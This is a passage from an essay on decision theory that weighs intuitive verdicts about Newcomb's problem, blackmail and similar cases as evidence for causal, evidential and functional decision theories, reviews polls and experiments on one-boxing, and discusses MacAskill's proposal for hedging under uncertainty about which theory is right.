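| The Frustrater | Take the envelope | Take a box | Take the envelope | Take the envelope |
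| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke |
| Evidential Blackmail | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |

Each theory conflicts with at least two of these verdicts, so its defenders must reject some judgements that other people find obvious. A new theory might do better than these three, but it would have difficulty matching the verdicts in both the second and fourth rows. The transparent boxes and the hitchhiker offer the same gains and losses for the same predicted behaviour. A theory that depends only on those things must recommend giving up the $1,000 in both cases or in neither, so it can't recommend taking both boxes and also paying the driver.

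## How much evidence is an intuitive verdict for or against a decision theory?

How much it should trouble someone that her theory conflicts with a few such verdicts depends on what sort of evidence a verdict is.

### Verdicts as data

Many philosophers treat verdicts about cases the way scientists treat observations. Cohnitz, in *Thought Experiments and the (Ir-)relevance of Intuitions in Philosophy*, discusses this "method of cases", in which an intuition about a hypothetical case counts, at least provisionally, against any theory that contradicts it. In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, Egan writes that he and many other philosophers became causal decision theorists because EDT endorsed irrational acts in a range of examples. He then uses the same method against CDT, introducing the Psychopath Button as a counterexample.

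This view requires only that someone can be surer of a verdict about a case than of any theory, even if verdicts are fallible. An astronomer may be surer of where she saw a planet than of the theory that puts it somewhere else. Similarly, a blackmail victim may be surer that she should pay $1 to avoid ruin than of any general theory of rational choice.

The weight of a verdict depends on how likely people would be to find it obvious if it were false. Suppose someone has a credence of 1/2 in CDT and 1/2 in FDT, and finds it obvious that the victim should pay even if the blackmailer predicts well enough for FDT to recommend refusing. Let a be the probability that she would find this obvious if CDT were right, and b the probability that she would find it obvious if FDT were right. Her credence in CDT should then become

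a / (a + b)

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, her credence in CDT rises to 90%. If a is still 0.9 but b is 0.6, it rises only to 60%. If a and b are equal, it doesn't rise at all, however strong her feeling is.

Several verdicts are weaker evidence than they seem if they have a common source. Three independent verdicts, each with a at 0.9 and b at 0.6, would raise her credence in CDT to about 77%. But she may want to pay the blackmailer, take both transparent boxes and avoid the bomb for the same reason, in which case the three verdicts are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

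Cohnitz warns that hypothetical cases have many uses, most of which don't involve intuitions. If the sun suddenly exploded, the earth would leave its orbit at once according to Newton's theory and about eight minutes later according to Einstein's. This example helps people understand the two theories without needing an intuition about what the earth would do. Newcomb's problem can be used in the same way, to show that U and V can rank the options differently. It becomes evidence against a theory only when someone adds that the theory's recommendation is wrong.

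### Verdicts and principles correcting each other

In the 1950s, Nelson Goodman described a less one-sided procedure for rules of inference. We amend a rule if it permits an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. John Rawls later used this procedure in his theory of justice and called its end point reflective equilibrium. He began from "considered judgements", which exclude judgements people make when they are frightened or stand to gain. For that reason, one might give less weight to a verdict about burning to death than to one about losing $100.

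In reflective equilibrium, we can reject an intuitive verdict because it conflicts with a principle. Most people think the man in Egan's case should not press the button. In *Push the Button* (2012), Ahmed argues that if they are right, then someone in another case must violate transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. He finds this untenable, so he rejects the verdict and concludes that CDT survives the counterexample, although he himself defends EDT.

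A theorist can also revise a principle to fit an intuitive verdict. *Egan and Agents* proposes a version of EDT for agents whom the usual formula would mislead, as it is said to do in Newcomb's problem. Such an agent replaces her conditional credences with fictional ones that are the same for every act. If she uses the same credence that the opaque box is full for both options, the evidential formula puts taking both boxes $1,000 ahead, whereas it usually recommends taking only one.

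This seems a fair description of how careful people revise their views, but it won't necessarily lead them to agree. Someone who is surer of the dominance argument than of any verdict about copies will end up defecting against her copy. Someone who is surer that she should cooperate will give up the dominance argument, or restrict it. Each can adjust her views until they are consistent without making a mistake by Goodman's standards, and the two will then be in Lewis's standoff.

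### The reasons behind a verdict

DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, thinks both of these approaches give verdicts a role that they can't have. He imagines a clever friend who has spent the weekend playing a dice game at a casino. When you ask why, the friend says that playing just seemed right. The rules were too complicated for him to work out the odds, but since he should obviously play, he thinks it makes sense to give a high probability to the outcomes in which he wins. DiGiovanni thinks decision theorists make the same mistake when they adopt a theory because it gives the answers they already wanted. His argument goes roughly like this:

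1. To claim that someone should choose A is to claim that she has decisive reasons to choose A.
2. So if anything supports the verdict, it is those reasons.
3. A strong feeling that she should choose A isn't one of the reasons and adds nothing to their support.
4. The feeling might still be evidence that there are good reasons nobody has yet identified.
5. But it is strong evidence of this only if such feelings have a good track record, or if people have had enough feedback to make them reliable.
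6. Where the reasons are hard to state, we have neither.
7. So once we have found the obvious reasons behind a verdict and judged them on their merits, the verdict has little further weight.

He applies this to two familiar cases. Like most people, he finds it obvious that one should smoke in the lesion case, seemingly for Lewis's reason, that choosing well isn't a matter of managing the news. He also finds it obvious that one should cooperate with an exact copy, seemingly because the copy is logically guaranteed to make the same choice. But that sounds like managing the news again. So he has to ask whether a logical guarantee can support a choice in some other way and, if it can't, whether managing the news is as bad as he thought.

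An FDT theorist might reply that you are the decision procedure that both players run, so you do bring about the other player's choice. DiGiovanni answers that he seems to be a human being, not an algorithm. There may be good arguments for the FDT theorist's view, but he doesn't think wanting to cooperate is one of them.

He makes the same complaint about Pascal's mugging. A stranger who has proved that he always tells the truth asks for $5,000 that you would otherwise give to charity. In return, he will roll a trillion-sided die and turn the universe into a utopia if it lands on seven. Most people wouldn't pay. A theorist could accommodate them by putting an upper limit on utility, so that a utopia isn't worth a trillion times as much as a life saved. DiGiovanni thinks the theorist should first consider whether she really values utopias and lives that way.

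He objects to treating a verdict as a justification in its own right, which he takes to be how reflective equilibrium is usually understood. He doesn't object to moving back and forth between verdicts and principles to discover reasons.

The first three steps count against verdicts less than they seem to. If your doctor tells you to stop taking a drug, she is claiming that there are reasons to stop, perhaps to do with your liver. Her advice is excellent evidence that those reasons exist, but it isn't one of them. A verdict could likewise be good evidence about reasons without being a reason. DiGiovanni allows for this in the fourth step, so his case against verdicts depends mostly on whether they are reliable.

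A companion essay, *When do intuitions need to be reliable?*, distinguishes between reporting an intuition as a prediction and reporting it to express how compelling one finds a norm. A grandmaster's feeling that White is winning is a prediction, and it is good evidence because she has analysed many positions and seen how the games ended. A beginner's feeling is very weak evidence. The law of noncontradiction is a norm, and it would be odd to tell someone that she can't rely on it because she has no experience of worlds where it fails.

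"The victim should pay" can be a prediction or the expression of a norm. If it is a prediction, it means that further thought would turn up good reasons for paying, and we can ask how often such predictions come true. If it expresses a norm, it doesn't need a track record, but DiGiovanni's first three steps then apply. Someone who finds paying compelling in itself, and not because of anything about the situation, hasn't explained what makes it worth choosing.

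### Reasons that nobody can state

Defenders of intuitive verdicts will say that people often judge well without being able to explain how. Native speakers, for example, can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing which rule it breaks. Musschenga, in *The epistemic value of intuitive moral judgements*, discusses the view of some social psychologists that moral intuitions are more reliable than conscious deliberation under certain conditions. So someone who finds it obvious that the victim should pay might be responding to something that no decision theorist has put into words.

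DiGiovanni agrees that we have probably missed some reasons, but doubts that our verdicts are a good guide to them. People get quick feedback when the reason behind a verdict is easy to state, because they soon see what it is. A reason that is hard to state may take years to find, so they get little practice in telling which of their feelings point to such reasons. He says he can't think of many examples and asks readers for some.

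The history of CDT supports him on this point. Philosophers took about ten years to develop the causal formula, but Nozick could already explain why one should take both boxes by pointing out that the contents of the opaque box were settled.

The comparison with native speakers also supports DiGiovanni, because other people correct native speakers' mistakes. Nobody has had similar feedback about which choices are rational from paying some near-perfect blackmailers and refusing others. Someone who faced a long series of them would learn only how much each choice cost her, and the two sides already agree about that.

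Still, a person who finds a conclusion incredible after going through all the arguments for it may have noticed a mistake she can't locate. People were right to reject Zeno's arguments that nothing moves long before anyone could say where the arguments went wrong. But they could see things moving, whereas someone who rejects FDT because refusing to pay $1 seems mad has no comparable way to check her judgment.

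### Principles rest on intuition too

DiGiovanni thinks that some reasons are compelling in themselves, whereas anyone who gives a verdict is claiming that there are reasons beyond it. On this view, verdicts can need reasons without requiring an endless chain of further reasons. DiGiovanni's example is another dice game. The friend pays $1 and gets $3 if a six-sided die comes up even, so he expects to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. If you ask why he gives each side the same probability, he can say that anything else would be arbitrary. He may have nothing more to say, but his answer seems good enough. Those who don't believe that any reasons are compelling in themselves can hold instead that reasons support one another.

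Schwarz also thinks decision theory rests on more than verdicts about cases, and in *On Functional Decision Theory* he complains that Yudkowsky and Soares write as if the standard theories had no other support. Philosophers also defend these theories with representation theorems, which derive the rule of maximising expected utility from more basic constraints on rational preferences, such as transitivity. But this defence works only for people who accept the constraints, and most people accept them because they seem obviously right.

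Intuitive principles also do not all favour the same theory. EDT follows from the principle that a rational agent never chooses an act when she could have chosen a more desirable one, where an act's desirability is its value as news. Causal decision theorists must reject this principle. Even Schwarz, a causal decision theorist, admits in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of his course text, that the evidential account initially seems more plausible.

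According to another principle, if you can infer that you would regard a certain option as best whatever you learned, you should choose it now. This resembles the reasoning in the example of the silent friend who can see into the opaque box. But Greene points out that someone who would take only one box even after seeing inside can accept the principle too, because she chooses the same way whether the box is open or closed. The principle therefore counts only against people who take one box but would change their choice if the box were open, as evidential decision theorists would.

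DiGiovanni's method therefore moves the dispute from verdicts to principles. He leaves open that someone who follows it will end up in favour of managing the news. The method would also weaken some arguments against CDT. He says it would arguably undermine most Dutch book arguments, because they show that a pattern of choices is bad without showing what is wrong with any one of them. Causal decision theorists say something similar about the buyer who pays 20 cents on Monday to avoid an offer on Tuesday.

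His exemption for norms may also be too generous. *When do intuitions need to be reliable?* acknowledges in a footnote that some people believe in normative facts that hold whatever anyone thinks. When these people call a principle compelling, they are also predicting that it is true, so they can ask whether intuitions about principles, as well as those about verdicts, are reliable.

### Familiar choices

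Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argued that calibrating our intuitions on everyday choices won't settle the dispute between CDT and EDT, because the two theories recommend the same acts in normal circumstances. CDT weights outcomes by the probability of the state, P(K), and EDT by the probability of the state given the act, P(K|A). These are equal whenever the act is no evidence about the state. For example, someone who has read the weather forecast doesn't think rain more likely because she has picked up her umbrella.

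The theories usually agree even when an act is slight evidence. Suppose one act would cause a gain of g, and another is a sign of some benefit, worth M, that neither act helps to cause. Let d be the difference between the agent's credences in the benefit conditional on the two acts. EDT favours the second act only if

d × M > g

In Newcomb's problem, g is $1,000 and M is $1,000,000, so d must be above 0.001. If the predictor is 99% accurate, d is 0.98. In ordinary life, a choice is seldom such good evidence of something so valuable without helping to cause it, especially once the agent has taken her own motives into account. Lewis would have disagreed, since he thought many ordinary Prisoner's Dilemmas were Newcomb problems. But *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?* supports Horwich, arguing that cases where decision rules disagree are rare and that we can often deal with them by changing other parts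 of the problem's description.

A person may therefore make thousands of sensible choices without learning anything that favours one theory over the other. When she first hears about Newcomb's problem, she has to extend her habits of judgement to a new kind of case, and she can do so in line with either theory without contradicting her experience. Similarly, someone who has only watched slow-moving objects has no basis for choosing between Newton and Einstein.

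Horwich rejected CDT on other grounds. He thought it more complex than EDT, and he objected that it makes every possible act irrational in some situations. This is a problem only for causal decision theorists who require a ratifiable act in cases like Death in Damascus. He also objected that CDT has an arbitrary bias about time, and that it separates what someone ought to do from what she ought to hope for. According to CDT, someone facing Newcomb's problem ought to hope that she will take one box, because that would be a sign that the million is there, but she ought to take both.

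These objections are the kind of reasons DiGiovanni wants, since none is a bare verdict about a case. But a causal decision theorist won't regard the last two as objections. She will say that the past and the future differ because acts have effects only in the future, and that hoping for something is different from being able to cause it.

Blackmail is even less useful for choosing between CDT and EDT. Both recommend paying once the threat has arrived, so a verdict about whether to pay then can't favour one over the other, and can only count for or against theories like FDT. Ordinary blackmail is little help in judging FDT either, because all three theories agree when the blackmailer can't tell who will pay.

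### Where our sense of blackmail comes from

A debunking argument is an argument that people would have an intuition whether or not it was correct. In the earlier calculation, that would make a and b nearly equal. *When do intuitions need to be reliable?* finds such arguments plausible for the footbridge case, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley only by pushing a man to his death. If we treat our reluctance to push him as evidence of some deeper reason not to, it matters where the reluctance came from.

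People developed their sense of how to respond to blackmail where threats recur, others hear who gave in, and blackmailers can judge their victims only roughly, unlike near-perfect predictors. Someone who gives in there can expect more threats. Anger and pride make people refuse, and over a lifetime refusing may leave them better off.

Schwarz argues that if evolution favoured people who refuse to give in to blackmail, it could have done so by giving them the sort of pride that makes even CDT recommend refusing. So people who feel strongly that one should never give in may be moved by pride, or by a rule that works well when threats recur. FDT instead recommends refusing because this blackmailer foresaw the choice. If people feel the same way about a threat that will stay secret and never be repeated, their feeling is weak evidence for FDT.

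The verdict "pay" is open to the same objection. If a blackmailer can't tell payers from refusers, the victim wasn't chosen for her readiness to pay, and she loses nothing by ignoring the possibility that she was. People who had only ever met such blackmailers would get used to ignoring that possibility, whether CDT or FDT was correct. We should therefore expect many of them to find it obvious that they should pay a near-perfect predictor too, even if they shouldn't.

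So the argument undermines both verdicts as predictions, but it doesn't show that either is false. People could also predict each other better than the argument assumes. Like the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker, they have always been able to read faces and reputations to some extent. If a blackmailer demands half of what the victim would lose by refusing, refusing is the better policy when refusers get less than half as many threats as payers, and a visibly fierce temper might deter that many. An FDT theorist could say that our pride is partly a response to being predicted. But causal decision theorists agree that a fierce temper can be useful, so its origin doesn't settle whether it is rational to refuse once a threat has been made.

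The argument may also undermine the principle that one should disregard what one can't change, but this is less clear. We came to find that principle obvious in the same surroundings, where following it did us little harm. A causal decision theorist may answer that she is stating a norm, not making a prediction. But then a defender of FDT can say the same about the principle that one should act on the best policy.

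We can also test a verdict by changing details that shouldn't matter. In Newcomb's Soda, CDT recommends the vanilla ice cream because the subject can't change which soda she drank. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, which defends a role for evidential reasoning, suggests that this verdict may seem right only because of the sums of money involved. If the bonus for eating vanilla were one cent instead of $1,000, chocolate would have a V of $900,000 and vanilla a V of about $100,000, but CDT would still recommend vanilla. Someone who is sure about vanilla at $1,000 but hesitates at one cent can't be relying only on the fact that the soda has already been drunk.

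### "Pay the blackmailer"

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz gives a reason for his verdict about the $1 demand. He considers the objection that people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed, and answers, "How is that even relevant?" He is relying on the intuitive principle that once someone is in a situation, how she came to be in it no longer matters.

Taken literally, that principle is too strong. A blackmailer's past conduct is evidence of whether he will come back for more, and a debt to a driver exists only because of something that happened earlier. Causal decision theorists mean only that once the agent's beliefs take account of the past, and her utilities cover everything she cares about, including keeping her word, the past gives her no further reason to prefer one act to another. In particular, they think it doesn't matter that people who would refuse seldom receive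 a threat, and FDT theorists deny this.

Suppose a causal decision theorist finds it obvious that the victim should pay, but only because she accepts the narrower principle. If she offers this verdict to an FDT theorist as evidence for the principle, she begs the question, because her verdict already assumes it. She also counts the same point twice if she treats the verdict and the principle as separate points in favour of CDT.

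But someone can be sure of the verdict without having a view about the principle. A newcomer to decision theory who finds it incredible that anyone would accept ruin to save $1 has some evidence against FDT, though the debunking argument suggests that it isn't strong. An FDT theorist may also privately feel that she would be mad not to pay. A critic who reminds her of this doesn't beg the question, because he is relying on something she already believes. Schwarz doesn't beg it either, since he concedes that his verdict is "not much of an objection" and goes on to give other arguments.

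We can test whether someone's verdict depends on the principle by checking whether she applies it elsewhere. Suppose she thinks the victim should pay the blackmailer, and also thinks the traveller in the city should pay the driver, even if the traveller cares only about her own life and money. The narrower principle supports the first verdict but conflicts with the second. She has to give up the principle or one of the verdicts, or find a relevant difference between a threat and a rescue.

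We could also vary the blackmailer's accuracy. Everyone agrees that the victim should pay $1 to someone who threatens people at random. Suppose the blackmailer gets steadily better at predicting who will pay, until FDT implies that the victim should refuse, but paying still seems just as obviously right. A causal decision theorist will say this is because his accuracy was never relevant. An FDT theorist will say our intuitions fail to respond to the feature that matters. So even a very stable verdict may not help them to agree.

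FDT theorists can also beg the question. The argument that one should refuse blackmail because people who refuse don't get blackmailed assumes that a good policy makes each act under it rational, which causal decision theorists deny. It is similarly circular to cite the verdict that one should refuse as independent support for that assumption.

### Why causal decision theorists need intuitions

A causal decision theorist would lose much of her own case if she told her critics that intuitions provide no evidence. Egan and others accepted CDT because they found EDT's recommendations irrational. Greene lists the intuition that rational choice concerns what one's acts would cause as one of the main obstacles to an evidential approach. Without any intuitions, she could still calculate U, but she couldn't explain why people should maximise U rather than maximise V or choose alphabetically.

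She can instead try to show that particular verdicts deserve little weight. In *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths*, Williamson (2019) argues that philosophers have relied too much on untutored intuition in cases like the Psychopath Button. He thinks causal decision theorists can justify pressing the button by the same commitments that lead them to take both of Newcomb's boxes.

Schwarz questions whether a rational person could be in that situation. Suppose pressing is rational and the man knows he is rational. Then he knows he will press. Since he believes that only a psychopath would press, he can't remain confident that he isn't one. So he could be in the situation described only if he thought he was irrational, and it isn't obvious that the norms of ideal rationality apply to someone like that.

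Evidential decision theorists can make similar replies about the smoking lesion. With the tickle defence, they already deny that a smoker who notices her own craving is in the situation described. They can add that if we shouldn't trust untutored intuitions about button cases, we may not be able to trust them about smoking cases either. A causal decision theorist who uses these replies to defend CDT has to explain why they don't also work for EDT.

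She could say that people accept a simple reason for the smoking verdict before they have heard of any theory, namely that refraining wouldn't protect the smoker from anything. But people who leave the button alone also have a simple reason, since a man who presses it will almost certainly have killed himself.

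## Do people share these intuitions?

Before Nozick published Newcomb's problem, he tried it on friends and students. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*, a book review, quotes his report that almost everyone thought it "perfectly clear and obvious what should be done", but that they split almost evenly on the answer and each half thought the other was being silly. Nozick gave no figures. Others have since put the question to tens of thousands of people, with results ranging from nine in ten choosing one box to about three in four choosing both.

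### What philosophers answer

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, surveyed philosophers in 2009 and 2020, asking "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" Respondents could accept an answer, lean towards it, or give another response, such as being undecided. The 2009 figures below come from the LessWrong essay *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* The 2020 figures come from PhilPeople's *Survey Results* and, for specialists in decision theory, from the forum post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*.

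| | Number | One box | Two boxes | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy undergraduates, 2009 | 217 | 18.4% | 16.1% | 65.4% |
| Philosophy faculty, 2009 | 931 | 21.3% | 31.4% | 47.4% |
| Decision theory specialists, 2009 | 31 | 25.8% | 61.3% | 12.9% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | 1,071 | 31.2% | 39.0% | 30.8% |
| Decision theory specialists, 2020 | 48 | 21% | 73% | about 6% |

In 2009, "other" included people who skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough. The 2020 percentages leave out 714 such people, so it is easier to compare only those who chose a side. Among those who did, 60% of faculty favoured two boxes in 2009 and 56% of philosophers did in 2020, when the survey covered many more departments. In departments comparable to those in the earlier survey, the 2020 figure was about 61%, so the balance of opinion there had hardly changed.

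Specialists favoured two boxes by 19 to 8 in 2009 and by about 35 to 10 in 2020. Undergraduates favoured one box by 40 to 35, close to the even split Nozick found, but more than half said they didn't know the problem well enough to answer.

These surveys are better evidence of philosophers' opinions than of their intuitions. The question didn't describe the problem, so the people who answered presumably already knew the problem, and many would have known the standard arguments too. A philosopher who feels drawn to one box but accepts the dominance argument would answer "two boxes".

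### Readers and viewers

Scientific American reported that, of the first 148 readers who wrote in to try to resolve the paradox, 89 would take only the closed box and 37 would take both. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, a paper about two later experiments, cites a larger count of the magazine's readers, in which 483 of 652 (74%) chose only the closed box. The magazine had printed an argument for each side, so readers' choices partly reflected which argument they found more persuasive.

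Yost and Mebius, in *The Obvious Problem That No One Can Agree On*, a video for the YouTube channel Veritasium, report that two-thirds of the more than 24,000 viewers who answered a poll chose one box. They also cite a 2016 Guardian poll in which 53.5% of more than 31,000 people chose one box. In LessWrong's 2012 survey of its users, 726 people chose one box and 78 chose two.

None of these polls used a random sample, and nobody was playing for real money. Having many respondents doesn't correct for this. With samples as large as the Guardian's and Veritasium's, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than one percentage point, but the two results are about 13 points apart, so either the audiences or the way the question was asked must have differed. A commenter on *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* noticed that the largest polls came closest to an even split, but the Veritasium poll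 doesn't fit that pattern.

### Experiments

MacCrimmon and Larsson ran the first controlled study in 1979, and 17 of their 19 participants chose one box. Some of them may have thought their choice could influence the earlier prediction. Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, tried to prevent this by telling participants that a computer program had made the prediction from an existing database. Of their 40 participants, 26 still chose one box.

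Shafir and Tversky put this down to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence something even though they don't believe they can. They took a similar view of people who cooperate more often in a Prisoner's Dilemma when they don't know the other player's choice than when they do. But this pattern needn't be a sign of confusion. An evidential decision theorist would also behave this way against someone like herself, since her choice is evidence about the other player's only until she learns what that player did.

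The two experiments in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* used a story about a game show. The host offers you $1,000, which you can take or refuse. A machine that has made two million predictions without a mistake has already predicted what you will do. If it predicted that you would refuse, $1 million has gone into your bank account. Refusing the $1,000 corresponds to one-boxing, and taking it to two-boxing.

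| | Mechanical Turk experiment | Prolific experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 343 | 320 |
| People left after exclusions | 99 | 92 |
| What the story says about the machine's method | Nothing | It collects information about you before the show |
| Questions to check understanding of the payoffs | Two | Four |
| Refused the $1,000 | 84 (85%) | 31 (34%) |
| Took the $1,000 | 15 (15%) | 61 (66%) |

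The researchers changed the story, the questions and the recruitment website at once, so we can't tell which change mattered. They suspect it was the questions, because Shafir and Tversky had also explained how the predictor worked and most of their participants still chose one box. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, the questions covered only cases where the machine predicted correctly. The Prolific experiment added questions about cases where the machine was wrong, which may have reminded people that their choice couldn't change whether the million was already in the account. The researchers conclude that the more clearly an experiment rules out any influence on the prediction, the more people will take both boxes.

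That may be right, but questions about all four outcomes also take people through the table that the dominance argument depends on. They draw as much attention to the machine's mistakes as to its successes, although it has never made a mistake. Neither set of questions seems neutral. The researchers also excluded about 71% of the people they recruited in each experiment for failing attention checks, not following instructions or answering a question about the stories wrongly. Since the Prolific participants had to get more questions right, those who remained may have been a different sort of person from those in the other experiment. Recruiting everyone from one website and randomly giving them two questions or four would help separate these explanations.

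### What an answer reveals

Someone can choose one box without being an evidential decision theorist. Dilip Ninan has argued that anyone facing Newcomb's problem should have at least a little credence that her choice affects what is in the box. If this credence is above 0.1%, CDT recommends one-boxing, by much the same calculation as for an agent who might be a simulation. So a participant who is only 99% sure that the story rules out such an influence can take one box and still be following CDT. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* suggests that many people treat any very strong correlation as causal, perhaps without noticing.

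People who take both boxes may also have a different problem in mind. One commenter on the survey of polls thinks most versions of the question amount to asking people whether they can fool the predictor. An evidential decision theorist who was confident she could fool it would also take both boxes.

The game-show experiments also tested more directly how two-boxers think. Participants imagined waking up after a night out, unable to remember whether they had taken the $1,000, and said which they would prefer to learn. Someone who follows CDT should hope to learn that she refused it, because that would be better news. But 56 of the 61 two-boxers in the Prolific experiment, and 9 of the 15 in the Mechanical Turk experiment, preferred to learn that they had taken it. Some may have thought they were being asked whether they stood by their choice. If not, most of them don't seem to distinguish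 a good choice from good news, although philosophers who defend two-boxing do.

The researchers also tested whether two-boxers care less about the past. They asked participants whether they would rather have a pain in the past than in the future, or a pleasure in the future than in the past. In the Prolific experiment, 38% of two-boxers and 42% of one-boxers had such a preference, so this doesn't seem to explain the difference between the two groups.

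Neither experiment varied the size of the prize or the accuracy of the machine, which affect EDT's advice but not CDT's. Varying them could reveal more about people's reasons. In the comments on the LessWrong essay, one reader said he would never risk a million dollars for an extra $1,000. When someone asked what he would do if the prize were only $1,500 and the predictor had been right 999 times out of 1,000, he first said he would take both boxes, then changed his mind. EDT still recommends one box in that case, because one-boxing has a V of $1,498.50 and two-boxing has a V of $1,001.50. If most one-boxers switched to two boxes when the prize fell to $1,500, this would suggest that they had been afraid of losing a fortune and weren't following EDT.

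### Blackmail, transparent boxes and Bomb

None of these polls or experiments asked about blackmail, transparent boxes or Bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares say that most people would take both transparent boxes. Schwarz, replying to a critic online, wrote that he would bet most people share his intuitions about blackmail, transparent boxes and Procreation, though he added that intuitions can be wrong. Their claims about what most people think may well be right, but they appear to be untested. The share of one-boxers differed by 51 percentage points between slightly different versions of the game-show experiment, so it is risky to guess how people would respond to a more complicated story.

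Even experts can reconsider which verdicts are obvious. In the same reply, Schwarz took back calling FDT's advice to cooperate with a copy "insane". He still thought the advice was wrong, but called the case tricky.

An experiment could test whether people's verdicts about blackmail change with how accurately the blackmailer predicts who would refuse. One group could read about a blackmailer who threatens people at random, and the other about a blackmailer who almost never threatens anyone who would refuse. Both groups would have to believe that the threat will stay secret and never be repeated.

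### Why specialists might differ from other people

Perhaps specialists favour two boxes because they understand the problem better. Stanovich and West (1999) discuss the principle that people who understand a norm of reasoning more deeply are more likely to accept it. If this principle applies to Newcomb's problem, the specialists' preference is some evidence for CDT. Hardman (2001) replied in *The understanding/acceptance principle* that there is little evidence that the principle can help us choose between rival theories of rationality. Moreover, about ten of the specialists in the 2020 survey chose one box, and they presumably understood the dominance argument as well as their colleagues.

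Training could produce the same pattern without improving anyone's judgement. Philosophy students learn about the problem in a profession where two-boxing is the more common view. On LessWrong, nearly all the posts on decision theory had argued for or assumed one-boxing, and 90% of the users who chose a side in 2012 were one-boxers. In another poll on the site, 77% of respondents were at least 80% sure that one-boxing was right. The essay that reports these figures suggests that users might have moved towards two-boxing if academic decision theorists had been arguing for it on the site. Its author, a one-boxer, also thinks that graduate students would move towards one-boxing if they read more computer science, particularly about programs that can read each other's code, but doubts that they would become as one-sided as LessWrong.

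Specialists may also have differed from other people before their training. In 2009, specialists were more likely than other philosophers to be atheists and to think the mind is physical, and both views were associated with two-boxing. Most theists who chose a side favoured one-boxing. According to a comment on *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, virtue ethicists favoured one-boxing by 112 to 100 and communitarians by 84 to 67. People who find one-boxing obvious might also be less inclined to specialise in a field where most of their colleagues think it is a mistake.

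The surveys didn't follow the same people over time, so they can't separate these explanations. Researchers could question students before and after a course in decision theory, and randomly vary which side's arguments they heard first. This would help distinguish the effects of teaching from initial differences between students. But if students changed their minds, we still wouldn't know whether they had understood something or had merely picked up their teachers' views.

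The satirical dialogue *Newcomb University* mocks the idea that the experts know better. In it, a trained expert puts his fingers in electrical outlets that shock only people like him. This is a version of the argument from wealth, and a causal decision theorist can reply to both in the same way.

Suppose that either one-boxing or two-boxing is correct and that everyone finds her own answer obvious. If people divide evenly, only half of them are right. Of the specialists who chose a side in 2020, either about 78% or about 22% are right, and we can't tell which without solving Newcomb's problem. So someone who calls her answer obvious needs a reason to trust her judgement over that of equally well-informed people who disagree. She might have one. For example, if better experiments showed that people choose one box only when they suspect that their choice affects its contents, their verdict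 would be poor evidence against CDT.

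## What should someone do who is unsure which decision theory is right?

Philosophers who have studied Newcomb's problem for years still disagree about it, so few people have good grounds for being certain of their own answer. The agent whom no reasoning can move is certain of CDT, but a human causal decision theorist is more likely to think that CDT is probably right and to have some credence in EDT or another rival. Even a small credence in a rival might affect what she should do, although nobody has persuaded her that CDT is false.

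MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, proposes that she weigh the theories by her credence in each and by how much is at stake according to each. He offers some motivation for this idea but doesn't try to prove it. For someone who divides her credence between EDT and CDT, the value of an act, A, is

M(A) = P(EDT) · V(A) + P(CDT) · U(A)

P(EDT) and P(CDT) are her credences in the two theories. MacAskill calls M the act's meta expected value and recommends the act with the highest M.

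In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, taking one box is $979,000 better according to EDT and $1,000 worse according to CDT. If e is her credence in EDT and the rest of her credence is in CDT, M favours one box when

e × $979,000 > (1 − e) × $1,000

which is to say, when e is above 1/980, or about 0.1%. Someone who is 95% confident of CDT is therefore well past the point at which she should take one box. The sum is the same if the predictor studied her as a small child, because neither V nor U depends on the date of the prediction.

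The threshold is higher for people who value their second half-million less than their first. In his doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), MacAskill says he would be roughly indifferent between $1,000 and a 1% chance of $1,000,000. If the predictor is perfect, the stakes for him are then 99 times as high under EDT as under CDT, and the threshold is 1%.

### Reasons to hedge

Weighing theories can lead someone to do what she knows is not the best act according to any of them. People sensibly do something similar when they are unsure of the facts. In one of MacAskill's examples, a doctor can't tell which of two illnesses her patient has. One drug would cure the first illness completely but kill him if he has the second, and another drug would do the reverse. A third drug would almost completely cure either. She should give him the third, although she knows that one of the others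 would be better.

MacAskill thinks we already hedge in this way between decision theories. His evidence is two versions of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. In the first, the transparent box contains a stick of gum, and the opaque box contains a million doses of a life-saving cure if the predictor expected the agent to leave the gum. In the second, the transparent box contains a million doses, and the opaque box contains another million doses and a stick of gum if the predictor expected her to take only that box. In both versions, EDT recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking two. MacAskill finds it clear that she should take one box in the first version, where doing so loses her only a stick of gum according to CDT, and two in the second, where doing so loses her only a stick of gum according to EDT.

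When MacAskill described the idea on LessWrong in *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem* (2013), Yudkowsky replied that people may be unable to believe in a perfect predictor. This is a good objection to the second version, because if the predictor is only 99% accurate, V is about 990,000 lives for one box and 1,010,000 for two, so EDT recommends two boxes as well. MacAskill answers a similar objection in his thesis by saying his verdicts would be the same if ten thousand lives replaced the gum. But even then, EDT recommends one box in the second version only if the predictor is more than 99.5% accurate, and people may find that hard to believe too.

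MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues give two further arguments in *The Evidentialist's Wager*. Suppose the transparent box is empty. According to CDT, it then makes no difference whether the agent takes it, but according to EDT, she should leave it. Someone who is 90% confident of CDT seems to have a reason to leave it and no reason to take it.

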